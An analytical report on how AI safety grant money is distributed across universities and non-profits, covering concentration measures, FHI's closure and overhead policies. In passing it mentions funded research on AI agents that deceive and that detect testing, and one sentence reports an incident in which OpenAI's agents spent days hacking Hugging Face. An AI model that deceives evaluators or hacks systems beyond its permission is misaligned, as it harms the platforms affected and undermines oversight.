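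The cutoff on grant size affects universities unequally. It excludes none of Georgetown's money, because all three of its grants are large. It excludes two thirds of Stanford's, which came in small and medium-sized awards. It also excludes all $2.5 million that Texas received, because the money came in two grants that were each below the cutoff.

The ranking above probably has a milder version of the same problem. Open Philanthropy counted more than 320 AI grants by 2025, and only about 60 appear here with a named university and an amount. Most of the others went to organisations outside universities, but some went to academics, including the early grants to Yale, UCLA and George Mason University. The missing academic grants are probably small and scattered, since the largest awards are the easiest to find.

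### Money through intermediaries

Adding money that reached universities indirectly makes little difference. About $3 million in grants through BERI, a charity that supports university groups, can be matched to particular universities, and around $2.2 million of that supported Berkeley, mostly CHAI.

The first of these grants, from July 2017, paid for services rather than research. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* records $403,890 for contractors and part-time staff to help CHAI. BERI had already done web development and event coordination for the centre and might later hire research engineers or illustrators. Part of the grant paid BERI's core staff, so crediting all of it to Berkeley slightly overstates the university's share.

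The largest BERI grant was for CHAI interns. Open Philanthropy updated the amount in May 2025 and now lists $1,050,000 over two years, apparently up from $500,000. Other universities received much less through BERI. BERI received $140,050 to work with David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge (Open Philanthropy), and $30,000 to support Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. BERI also ran Stanford's $400,000 summer programme.

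Including these grants raises Berkeley's total to $31.4 million. The concentration index falls from 0.34 to 0.33 because Georgetown received none of the added money. If Georgetown is excluded, the index rises from 0.20 to 0.21 because Berkeley received most of the added money. The six largest university recipients still account for 86 percent of the total.

FAR.AI's $12 million fund could have a larger effect. One of its four named academics works at ETH Zurich and another at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each university has only about $130,000 in known direct grants, so a $500,000 award would make its total nearly five times as large. Unless FAR.AI publishes the amounts, outsiders can't tell whether it spread the money more widely or gave most of it to Berkeley.

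### Crediting Cambridge with British foundation money

Cambridge ranks low partly because of which donors the table covers. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded Cambridge £10 million (about $15 million at the time) for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. If all of it counted, Cambridge would rank fourth, ahead of Stanford and Oxford.

One reason to leave the award out is that it came a year before the period covered here. Another is that the centre also studies the ethics and social effects of AI, and much of that work has little to do with catastrophic risk. The centre also shares its work with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Stuart Russell's $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust was probably Berkeley's part of this award, so counting the full £10 million at Cambridge would probably credit it with Berkeley's money.

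Adding $15 million to Cambridge and leaving out Georgetown moves the two measures of concentration in opposite directions. The six well-known universities' share rises from 82 to 85 percent, while the Herfindahl index falls from 0.20 to 0.17. The well-known universities together have more of the money, but it is divided more equally among them.

Adding one large grant to Cambridge alone can show that its rank is unreliable, but not what the rank should be, because a fuller count of British donors would probably add money at Oxford too.

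### Before and after 2023

The money has become considerably less concentrated since 2023, even with Georgetown excluded from the earlier period. The table below counts the projects of unknown size as separate small recipients in both periods and omits $0.9 million in undated grants.

| | 2016–2022 | 2016–2022 without Georgetown | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money counted | $160.1M | $58.2M | $53.0M |
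| Share of the six largest | 90% | 74% | 60% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Berkeley's share | 13% | 36% | 15% |

Georgetown has no known grant in the second period, which explains the biggest part of the change. Much of the rest comes from Berkeley, whose share of the money going to universities other than Georgetown fell by more than half. Berkeley, MIT, Oxford and Stanford still received half of the money after 2023, but their amounts were much closer together, from $5.9 million to $8.1 million each.

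Grants to Ohio State, ETH Zurich and Hebrew University only slightly reduced the concentration of the money after 2023. The three received $4.2 million in total, nearly two thirds of which went to Hebrew University. Without those grants, the six largest recipients would have had 64 percent of the money instead of 60, and the concentration index would have been 0.09 instead of 0.08. ETH Zurich's $130,000 is too small to noticeably affect either measure.

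Universities with no dated grant of known size before 2023 received $16.9 million from 2023 on, or 39 percent of the money that can be matched to a university. Texas, NYU, Maryland and Princeton each received more of this than Ohio State, largely through the benchmark call.

Ohio State shows how a university can enter the field quickly. Huan Sun received two grants from Coefficient and an award from Schmidt Sciences in the same year (TDAI, 2025). One of the Coefficient projects covers reasoning failures such as the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B can't work out that B is A.

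More universities and institutes have received funding since. In December 2025 Pascal Poupart at Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi at Carleton University received $412,500 over two years for research on the safety of AI agents, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Thilo Hagendorff at Stuttgart received money from Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences to study deception by AI agents and models that can tell when someone is testing them. The University of Stuttgart's *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety* (2026) gives no amount.

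Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen received $1 million from Coefficient Giving for his AI safety research (ELLIS Institute, *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*, 2026). The ranking excludes this grant and Coefficient's $2 million for Mila in Montreal because neither institute is a university. Counting both as academic recipients would make the money slightly less concentrated.

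Counting each grant in its award year makes the break look sharper than it would have felt to the people spending the money. If the funds are spread evenly over their terms, about $20 million of Georgetown's money, $10.5 million of MIT's and $7 million of Berkeley's belongs to 2023 or later.

The records for 2023 to 2026 are also incomplete, and one large missing award could reverse much of the fall in the index. Adding a hypothetical new $20 million grant to Berkeley would raise the index from 0.08 to 0.18, close to the earlier period's level when Georgetown is excluded.

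### Compared with federal research money

US federal funding gives an idea of how concentrated university research money normally is. Federal agencies committed $46.9 billion to 1,125 institutions in fiscal year 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics report *In FY 2024, Federal Science and Engineering Support for Higher Education Declined* (2026). The six largest recipients, Johns Hopkins, Michigan, Washington, UC San Diego, Columbia and UC San Francisco, received $6.8 billion, or 15 percent of the total. The Herfindahl index across all institutions is only about 0.01.

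Gowder, writing for the American science policy organisation SSTI, calculates that the top 20 universities together receive 35 percent of the federal money. Berkeley alone has almost as large a share, 34 percent, of the named AI safety money outside Georgetown.

Federally funded computer science is a closer comparison than federal research as a whole, which covers every science and has a top 25 made up almost entirely of recipients with a medical school or hospital. Computer science funding is also more concentrated than federal research funding overall. It totaled $2.6 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*.

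| | Share of the six largest | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, broad count | 81–92% | 0.26–0.34 |
| AI safety without Georgetown | 66–86% | 0.12–0.20 |
| Federal computer science | 38% | 0.03 |
| All federal science and engineering | 15% | 0.01 |

AI safety money outside Georgetown is therefore at least four times as concentrated as federal computer science money by the index, and roughly twice as concentrated by the ratio. Johns Hopkins is an outlier in federal computer science funding, as Georgetown is in AI safety funding. It is the largest recipient, and NCSES includes in its total the federal funding for the Applied Physics Laboratory, a big research centre that the university runs. Without Johns Hopkins, the next six universities have 33 percent of the remaining computer science money.

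Some of the gap exists because the field is too small to support a thousand universities. The total outside Georgetown, $112 million over a decade, would pay for only about 80 grants of the size Coefficient typically gave universities in 2025. Funding after 2023 is closer to the federal pattern, with an index of 0.08, but the six largest recipients still received 60 percent of the money.

Different universities also lead in AI safety funding and federal computer science funding. The largest recipients of federal computer science money are Johns Hopkins, Georgia Tech, Texas, Carnegie Mellon, Southern California and Penn State. Only Texas and Carnegie Mellon also appear by name in the AI safety ranking, although Penn State shared in a benchmark grant to the Center for Open Science. Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and NYU have 72 percent of the AI safety money attributed to named universities, excluding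 Georgetown, but under 4 percent of federal computer science spending. Their federal share is somewhat understated because Berkeley reports only $2.7 million in computer science. Its computer scientists share a department with electrical engineers, which probably explains the low figure.

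## Why does the money gather at a few universities, and what follows from it?

Donors may concentrate their money at a few universities because they back particular people. If so, the money should go to a small number of named researchers and follow them when they move. Donors may also find grantees through friends and colleagues, in which case open calls would probably reach different universities. Renewals could widen the lead of the universities that won grants first. It is also possible that the leading computer science departments would win under any system, in which case a government agency would choose the same ones.

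The grant records are most consistent with a donor repeatedly funding a few people. Personal networks probably matter too, though it is hard to tell how much. Departmental reputation explains surprisingly little.

### Repeat grants to a few groups

Coefficient Giving gave most of its university money to groups that it funded more than once.

| Group | First known award | Later awards |
|---|---|---|
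| CSET, Georgetown | $55.0M | $46.9M |
| CHAI, Berkeley | $5.6M | $12.2M |
| Neil Thompson, MIT | $0.6M | $19.8M |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1.1M | $2.6M |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $1.3M | $1.5M |
| Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1.5M (with Sergey Levine) | $0.8M |
| Total | $65.0M | $83.7M |

These six groups received 79 percent of the $187.8 million that donors are known to have given to named universities. The later awards make up 45 percent of that total, or 43 percent without Georgetown.

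A renewal may show that a donor prefers familiar people, or that the first grant went well. Thompson's first award looks like a trial, since the next was far larger. But renewals can't explain the first grants. Coefficient gave CSET $55 million before the centre had published anything, largely because it trusted the founding director. Renewals can also stop, as neither CSET nor CHAI has a known direct grant since 2021.

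The strength of a university's computer science department alone does not explain how much AI safety money it receives. Rankings usually place Carnegie Mellon's computer science alongside that of Berkeley, Stanford and MIT, and it is among the six largest recipients of federal computer science money, yet its known AI safety grants total only $1.1 million. Georgetown's money was unrelated to a computer science department.

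The money may also be concentrated because safety researchers are concentrated at a few universities. There seems to be no reliable count of academic safety researchers by university, so nobody can directly compare where the money and the researchers are. But donors clearly had few professors to choose from at first. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Nick Bostrom at Oxford were among the few established academics who took it up early.

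That explains the first few years better than the later ones. In 2023 a student organiser at Stanford complained that his university lagged behind Berkeley, where younger professors already worked on alignment. By then Coefficient had been funding such work at Berkeley for seven years, so its grants had helped create the supply of researchers.

### Who wins when anyone can apply

Personal connections save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, told Transformer that someone he knew was "just so much easier" to take on than a stranger. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* programme relied on nominations from experts for a similar reason. Many safety researchers and funders also live and work in the San Francisco Bay Area, near Berkeley and Stanford.

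If connections alone determined who got funded, open calls would fund a very different set of universities. The table compares the share of known university money that went to the six best-known universities (Berkeley, Stanford, MIT, NYU, Oxford and Cambridge) under different methods of awarding grants. Some grants are listed under a call because their subject and date match it, but Coefficient has not confirmed those links.

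| How Coefficient chose | Known university money | Share for the six |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly its own search, 2016–2021, without Georgetown | $27.5M | nearly all |
| Largest 2025 grants outside any known call | $16.8M | 74% |
| Benchmark call, 2024 | $11.0M | 54% |
| Follow-up benchmark call, 2025 | $5.3M | 100% |
| Technical research call, 2025 | $2.1M | 0% |
| AI governance call, 2025 | $0.6M | 0% |

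The four calls together gave the six universities 59 percent, compared with 74 percent from Coefficient's own choices in 2025. That gap is modest and rests on a few dozen grants at most. The much bigger fall in their share since 2021 may be due as much to the field's growth as to the open calls. More professors now work on safety, so even a donor who relied only on contacts would probably know people at more universities.

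The NSF programme that Coefficient partly paid for is a stricter test, because the agency's own reviewers chose the winners. Its first 11 projects involved 15 institutions, including Wisconsin, Pennsylvania, Virginia, Nebraska and South Carolina. Berkeley appeared twice, each time as the second-named partner. Stanford, MIT and NYU did not appear, and Oxford and Cambridge, as foreign universities, could not normally have applied. If all projects were the same size and partners split the money equally, Berkeley received 9 percent of the money.

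This is strong evidence that the selection process affects which departments win, but weaker evidence of favouritism, because the NSF was funding somewhat different research. Many of its projects concern robots, self-driving vehicles or power grids, which attract control engineers more than specialists in language models. The law that created the NSF also directs it to avoid "undue concentration" of research. And the list covers only part of the programme, since NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set a second deadline in January 2024.

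For comparison, another private donor, Schmidt Sciences, funded 27 projects as the first in a programme to develop practical methods for testing AI systems (Schmidt Sciences, *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). Two of them went to the University of Illinois (Adams, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, 2025). Carnegie Mellon University announced another for Zico Kolter, who also sits on OpenAI's board, and Ohio State won a fourth. None of these three universities is among the six, but four projects out of 27 are weak evidence, especially as less famous universities may be keener to publicise an award.

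### When professors move

Allan Dafoe is the clearest example of money following a person. Coefficient supported his work at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018, after he moved there. At Oxford he started an AI governance programme within the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The programme grew into the institute's largest team (Sandberg 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*), and in 2021 it left the university to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

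Christian Tarsney may be another case. The Global Priorities Institute, a former Oxford research centre, lists Tarsney among its staff authors. Tarsney co-leads the work that Coefficient funded at the University of Texas at Austin in December 2024. So UT Austin, one of the universities that seem to have entered the field recently, did so partly with a researcher from an old centre.

The evidence on Krueger is less clear. When he was at Cambridge, Open Philanthropy gave BERI a grant for work with him, and the grant named him rather than the university. He is now at the University of Montreal, which has no known direct grant. Coefficient funded Mila, in the same city, but there is no public evidence that the grant was for his work.

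A university can lose a well-funded researcher and still move up the ranking. Samuel Bowman of NYU went to work at the AI company Anthropic, where charitable research grants would be unlikely to follow him. NYU's one large grant is for a benchmark of cyber operations, a different subject from Bowman's earlier awards for language model alignment.

Four cases are too few to show how often money follows people, but they suggest that a university's funding total is a poor measure of its lasting strength in the field, because a single appointment or departure can change that total.

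### Donors and students at Stanford

In 2023 the Washington Post reported that technology philanthropists were recruiting students at Stanford and other elite universities. It described AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, many led by students whom Open Philanthropy was paying. An undergraduate who led a group could earn as much as $80,000 annually. The funding could also include $14,500 towards the leader's health insurance and a yearly budget of as much as $100,000 for the group itself.

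Besides objecting to the money, the critics in the article called the movement unscientific and compared its claims to religion. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on ethical AI, said that "the conversation is just hijacked" and that this drew attention away from harms such as racist mortgage algorithms. The investor Marc Andreessen had nearly the opposite complaint, that fear of AI would slow the technology's progress.

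Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped start the university's Existential Risks Initiative with the donor's money, worried about academic standards. Researchers were posting their work on shared forums and revising it in response to comments. He thought this made the work readable but bypassed expert review, and he called it an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". The founder of Stanford's student group had written that it would recruit students first and "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", because he feared such outreach would damage the group's reputation.

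Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that harms such as algorithmic racism deserved a robust response. He argued that these harms and the more extreme risks both came from AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. He said the foundation had concentrated on the extreme risks because others were neglecting them, partly because those risks seemed speculative. Levine compared this to its work on pandemics before the coronavirus.

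His reply is a good reason for a donor to choose the subject, but it doesn't address the worry about how much influence one donor should have over students. That worry would remain even if everyone agreed that the risks were real.

The Post reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on building a "pipeline" of talent, but that sum included think tanks, YouTube channels and research funding. Campos and Schiff put the foundation's grants to the whole field at $330 million by 2023, so the Post was probably counting more broadly. But university grant totals understate the influence the Post described, because fellowships go directly to students, and a campus can have a well-paid safety group without the university receiving anything.

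### The charge of a near-monoculture

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made a broader criticism in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that the field's mainly technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, could limit the dangers. Campos and Schiff credit them with calling AI safety a "near-monoculture".

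Campos and Schiff trace this culture to the field's origins. Many of its founders came from transhumanism, which favors using technology to radically change human beings, and from the "rationalist" community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money or careers, joined later. There were no university courses or qualifications in AI safety, so donors had to judge people without the usual academic signals. That made it easier for unconventional researchers to enter the field, and probably also led donors to rely on shared beliefs in place of credentials.

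The same account gives reasons to doubt that everyone in the field thinks alike, including about what to fund. People in the field disagree about whether OpenAI and Anthropic have made the world safer or more dangerous. Some want to use language models to automate safety research, while others want to pause AI development until someone finds a technical solution.

Fashions in research are a better example of the problem. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, attracted a surge of interest that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called "misguided". He attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students' need for advisers and funders' need for grant recipients had pushed some academics who study language towards the topic.

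A publication that gets most of its funding from Coefficient ran these criticisms, which is slight evidence that grantees can speak freely. A professor awaiting a grant renewal might feel less free.

Spreading the same money across more universities wouldn't necessarily make the field more varied. Georgetown's policy analysts, Thompson's economists at MIT and Russell's computer scientists at Berkeley already do very different work. If thirty universities shared the money but all studied interpretability, the research would be less varied than it is now.

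### The case for a few strong centres

Splitting money among too many recipients can leave each with too little to be useful. If Coefficient had split CHAI's first grant equally among 20 universities, each would have received about $56,000 a year, slightly less than the $58,000 a year Coefficient spent on each doctoral student in its 2019 fellowship class.

A small, varied budget can pull a centre away from its main work, as it did at FHI in its early years. At first FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, Bostrom. Between 2005 and 2016 about 60 percent of its funding came from the Oxford Martin School, 20 percent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. Sandberg, who joined in 2006, writes that members sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills. The Amlin money paid for research on errors in insurers' catastrophe models,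 which was useful but not what the institute was set up to study.

Larger and less restricted grants changed that. FHI grew to around 40 staff and started a two-year programme for young researchers and a scholarship for doctoral students. One of its administrators became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jan Leike and Owain Evans both worked at FHI. Leike later helped develop the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, and Evans helped create a widely used test of AI truthfulness.

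Such people might have done equally good work elsewhere, and Sandberg acknowledges that his account isn't unbiased. Still, gathering them in one centre plausibly helped while the subject had little standing in other departments. The case for concentration has weakened as more departments have taken up the subject. Transformer quotes Saphra calling safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia, so donors no longer need to create a place where it is accepted. Sandberg concludes that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than large sums.

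### How the Future of Humanity Institute closed

Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, after 19 years, although the institute still had money. The donation behind Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Sandberg reports that a large part of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and later stopped them. The unspent money may explain why the public record shows less than the full package. It also means that adding FHI's grants to Oxford's total would overstate what its researchers could use.

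The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) attributed its closure to "administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. According to the statement, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The hiring freeze was especially damaging because FHI normally hired people for two or three years and extended only about 30 percent of their contracts, so it was bound to shrink quickly without new appointments.

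Former staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough describes a donor's offer to expand a successful COVID-19 forecasting project. The university found the offer too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers.

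FHI also caused some of its own problems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough lists minor offences such as travelling without risk assessments and leaving the faculty to pay for a forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and somewhat failed to reorganise as it grew.

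Philosophers earned standing by publishing in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. The institute had also become larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff weren't philosophers. Open Philanthropy's money contributed to this imbalance by letting FHI grow without satisfying conventional academic funders.

FHI also brought its donor, Open Philanthropy, into the dispute by asking it to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university did not take this well, but their account does not show whether it affected the outcome.

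The best-known scandal, over a racist email Bostrom wrote in 1996, came too late to have started the decline. He published the email and apologised for it in January 2023, more than two years into the freeze. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, an online discussion of the closure, a participant who had been consulted for a review of FHI's position says relations were already "highly dysfunctional" before the controversy. The fall of FTX in late 2022, which embarrassed many of the institute's allies, also came too late to have started the decline.

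Either scandal could still have influenced the final decision. Bostrom says he asked, and the university denied any connection with the email, citing a lack of operational capacity. In its own statement, Oxford says only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. The student newspaper Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reports Bostrom's complaint of a "pressure to conform". Another participant in the online discussion sympathised with the university, because the line between research and activism at FHI had become blurred.

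The faculty's freeze, not a shortage of money, was therefore the immediate cause of FHI's decline. The faculty's reasons for imposing it are much less certain, because nearly all the detailed evidence comes from people who worked at FHI, and the faculty's chair declined to be interviewed.

Ough noted in 2024 that a comparable body in the same faculty, the Global Priorities Institute, had survived, perhaps because its work looked more like ordinary academic research. The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its website gives no reason, so we can't assume the two closures had the same cause. Coefficient continued to fund Oxford, but its large 2025 grant there went to the Oxford Martin School, outside the philosophy faculty.

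### Few recipients and few donors

FHI's closure shows the danger of relying on a few recipients. A department's hiring rules or a director's poor relations with colleagues can stop a large part of a field's work, even when donors are willing to pay. MIT has a similar weakness because nearly all its known money depends on Thompson. Donors can reduce this risk by supporting more universities, or by supporting several groups within one university, as Coefficient does at Berkeley.

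Concentration among donors is a separate problem and, by the available figures, a more extreme one. About 95 percent of the known university money came from Coefficient, including grants that can't be broken down by university. The Herfindahl index is therefore about 0.9 for donors, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 for recipients. These figures somewhat exaggerate the imbalance because Coefficient publishes more about its grants than most donors do, but no plausible correction would remove it.

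If Coefficient lost interest in academic research, Berkeley, MIT and Georgetown could all lose money at once, and having 50 other universities on the list wouldn't protect them. Funding can disappear quickly, as it did when the FTX Future Fund collapsed within a year of opening. If a donor misjudged which research matters, the mistake would also affect every university that depended on that donor. Researchers might avoid conclusions that the donor would dislike, although there is little direct evidence that they have.

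Some ways of spreading the money address only one of these problems. FAR.AI's fund puts another organisation between Coefficient and the professors, but the money still comes from Coefficient and professors still need a personal recommendation to be considered. The NSF programme brought in independent reviewers, a wider set of universities and public money.

Schmidt Sciences is a separate source of money from Coefficient, but the two have sometimes funded the same people, including Daniel Kang at Illinois, Huan Sun at Ohio State and Thilo Hagendorff at Stuttgart. Those three are less vulnerable if either donor withdraws, but having a second donor in the field doesn't help researchers whom neither has funded.

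## Why does most of the money go to organisations outside universities?

Universities received at most about a fifth of AI safety philanthropy in 2024 and 2025, and Coefficient Giving's three largest named awards of 2026 all went elsewhere. No major funder seems to have published an argument against giving to universities, and Coefficient's 2025 call for technical research slightly favoured them. It offered start-up money to new professors, while anyone founding a research organisation outside academia had to meet a higher standard and undergo more checks, according to Open Philanthropy.

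Most of the donors' reasons can be seen in what they ask applicants for and how they describe their own work. Urgency explains much of their preference for organisations outside universities, while the cost of university overhead explains very little.

### Speed, pay and computing

The head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within a few years. The reasons included rapid technical progress, the rise of AI systems that write software, and AI companies' growing revenue. If that forecast is right, money is worth more to an organisation today than in two years, because hiring and planning take time.

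Coefficient has shortened its own procedures accordingly, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This allowed it, for example, to approve $10 million in 12 days for Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

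Few university labs could use new money as fast as Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity with its new grant. A professor who wanted to triple a lab would normally have to wait for the next round of doctoral admissions and then find time to supervise the larger group.

Speed also depends on the donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds take six to eight months, according to SFF (2026). Its quicker "speculation grants" usually take a few weeks to a month, plus about 20 working days for payment. An academic applying to Coefficient's 2025 call could have had an answer sooner than a non-profit in SFF's main round.

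Academic publishing also causes delay. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026), a call for work on how AI could let a small group seize lasting control, asked for useful results in months rather than years. Longview's typical grant was to last 6 to 18 months, far less than a doctorate. The request also said projects should not "merely aim to marginally advance the literature". Advancing the literature is much of what a doctoral student must do to graduate and a young professor to get tenure.

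Independent organisations can also have experienced researchers work full-time on one problem. By contrast, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan planned to give their Coefficient-funded project at Berkeley only about a fifth of their time. Non-profits can also pay more. Manifund lists two engineering jobs at SFF's sister company at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. A university would usually struggle to match that, because it would mean paying an engineer more than most of its professors.

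That report about Meta comes from *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) and written by four of its leaders. They admit that universities lack the computing power, data and mix of researchers and software engineers needed to train people to build large models. Coefficient, meanwhile, encourages the organisations it funds to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries.

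A lack of computing power is the easiest of these problems for a donor to solve. Coefficient, for example, gave Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley $2.6 million for computing. If most university labs are short of computing power, this is partly because donors have seldom paid for it.

### Who pays the overhead

Most of the funders with a published policy cap universities' overhead. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving allow 10 percent of direct costs. The company OpenAI sets the same limit for its own grants, according to its *Indirect costs / overhead policy*. Schmidt Sciences is stricter, allowing overhead only if the grant agreement permits it, and then no more than 10 percent of the total award, according to its *FAQs*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) allowed 15 percent in its 2015 call, according to its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015). SFF's guidance for applicants mentions no limit.

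The caps at Coefficient, Longview and OpenAI apply only to universities and colleges. Longview tells other applicants that it is "usually not at all concerned" about the percentage of a budget that goes to operating expenses. Schmidt Sciences applies its rule to all applicants. Stricter limits for universities are common elsewhere in philanthropy. The Heising-Simons Foundation, for example, accepts up to 15 percent from universities but sets no fixed rate for other organisations, because it wants to fund the true cost of their work.

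These limits make university research cheap for the donor. Leading research universities often charge the US government 60 to 70 percent of direct costs for overhead, according to The Scientist's *Indirect Cost Caps*. At 65 percent, a $1 million grant would leave about $606,000 for the research itself. Under Coefficient's cap, it leaves about $909,000, or 50 percent more. If the 65 percent rate applied to every direct cost, the university would forgo about $500,000 in overhead by accepting the cap.

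Universities accept such terms to keep labs running, retain staff and avoid gaps in long projects, as NEA's *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* explains. Smaller institutions find the terms harder to accept because they have fewer other sources of money. Low caps may therefore be a minor reason why AI safety money is concentrated at rich universities.

Some universities try to recover the overhead that a grant doesn't cover. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* describes a policy of doing this for awards from non-profits, with exemptions for postdoctoral fellowships, early-career awards and capital equipment. A project grant with capped overhead might therefore be more trouble for an established Harvard professor than for a new one. In its 2025 call, Coefficient suggested avoiding the problem by sending the money through the university's gift office, if the university waived overhead on gifts.

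The Ford Foundation admitted, in a statement reproduced on a University of California page, that it had been a willing participant in a "charade" by paying 10 percent for overhead on project grants. Ford was writing about non-profits in general, but universities face the same shortfall in overhead funding.

Universities may find the shortfall harder to cover in future. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed capping overhead on National Institutes of Health grants at 15 percent, but a federal court blocked the plan, according to NAFSA's *NIH Caps Indirect Costs*. If a similar cap took effect across the government, universities would have less federal overhead money to support research for donors who pay too little overhead.

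### What $1 million buys

The example below compares a university lab that hires doctoral students with a non-profit that hires engineers. Both spend $200,000 on computing, an assumed figure. The university charges the maximum overhead Coefficient allows, and the non-profit spends the same amount on rent and administration.

| | University lab | Independent non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead, or rent and administration | $91,000 | $91,000 |
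| Computing | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Left for people | $709,000 | $709,000 |
| One person for a year | $58,000 | $325,000 |
| Years of work | 12.2 | 2.2 |

The student figure is what Coefficient spent per person each year on its 2019 doctoral fellowships. The engineer figure is the bottom of the salary range at SFF's sister company plus 30 percent for payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions, the same allowance as in the field-wide tally of January 2025. Those engineers build grantmaking software, so their pay is only a rough guide to what a safety researcher earns.

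Two checks give similar results. The tally suggests that a person costs an organisation about twice their salary once computing, offices and travel are included, so $1 million would pay for about two years of an engineer on $250,000. This multiple is rough, since total expenses were 1.6 times wages at one non-profit and 3.3 times at another. At universities, the gift to Levine and Dragan paid for four students over four years. At the same rate, $1 million would pay for about 11 years of student work and one year of a professor's time.

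On these figures, the non-profit is better value only if a year of an engineer's work is worth more than about five and a half years of a student's. That is plausible for building complicated experiments on large models, since students take courses, teach, and spend their first years learning how to do research. It seems much less likely for theoretical work such as Scott Aaronson's project at Texas.

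The gap comes almost entirely from differences in pay, so it shrinks when pay is more similar. Student costs have risen since 2019, and at $100,000 per student per year the lab would get only seven years of work. Many independent researchers have received stipends of about $100,000, and an organisation that paid its staff the same would get nearly as much work for its money as the lab.

Where a project is based also matters less to its cost as computing takes up more of the budget. Steinhardt's computing grant is about $860,000 a year, and at that rate his lab would use up the example's $200,000 in under three months. A project that spends four fifths of its money on computing costs much the same wherever it is based.

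### What universities offer in return

The twelve years of student work would also produce two or three new researchers with doctorates. This is probably the best reason to fund a university, because donors complain of a shortage of people. Coefficient wrote in its September 2026 account that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Non-profits also train people, but their main product is research.

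Independence from AI companies is only a limited reason to fund universities instead of non-profits. The companies employ a large part of the technical safety workforce, and a researcher who hopes to join one may hesitate to criticise it. A tenured professor has less to fear, but some professors also have company ties, and people at non-profits can be just as independent. For example, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that depends on donors, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

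Universities differ more clearly from companies in how openly they share research. Stanford HAI points out that Google DeepMind has introduced six-month embargoes on some research and no longer publishes technical details of its leading models. Four of the institute's leaders want universities to keep data and models open and to build larger teams that combine computer science with social science and ethics. Their institute would benefit from funding for this work, but their complaint about secrecy is still valid. It applies less to non-profits, which usually publish their work.

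Universities also have a tradition of outside review, which some donors use. FLI sent the full proposals in its 2015 call to confidential expert reviewers, most of them professors, and a committee could cut or end a grant each year. Schmidt Sciences uses external reviewers and its own staff in its 2026 call on trustworthy AI. This is slower than Coefficient's single extra approval, but it makes a donor's blind spots less likely to decide the outcome. Researchers at non-profits can submit papers for peer review too, but they have less reason to because their careers don't depend on it.

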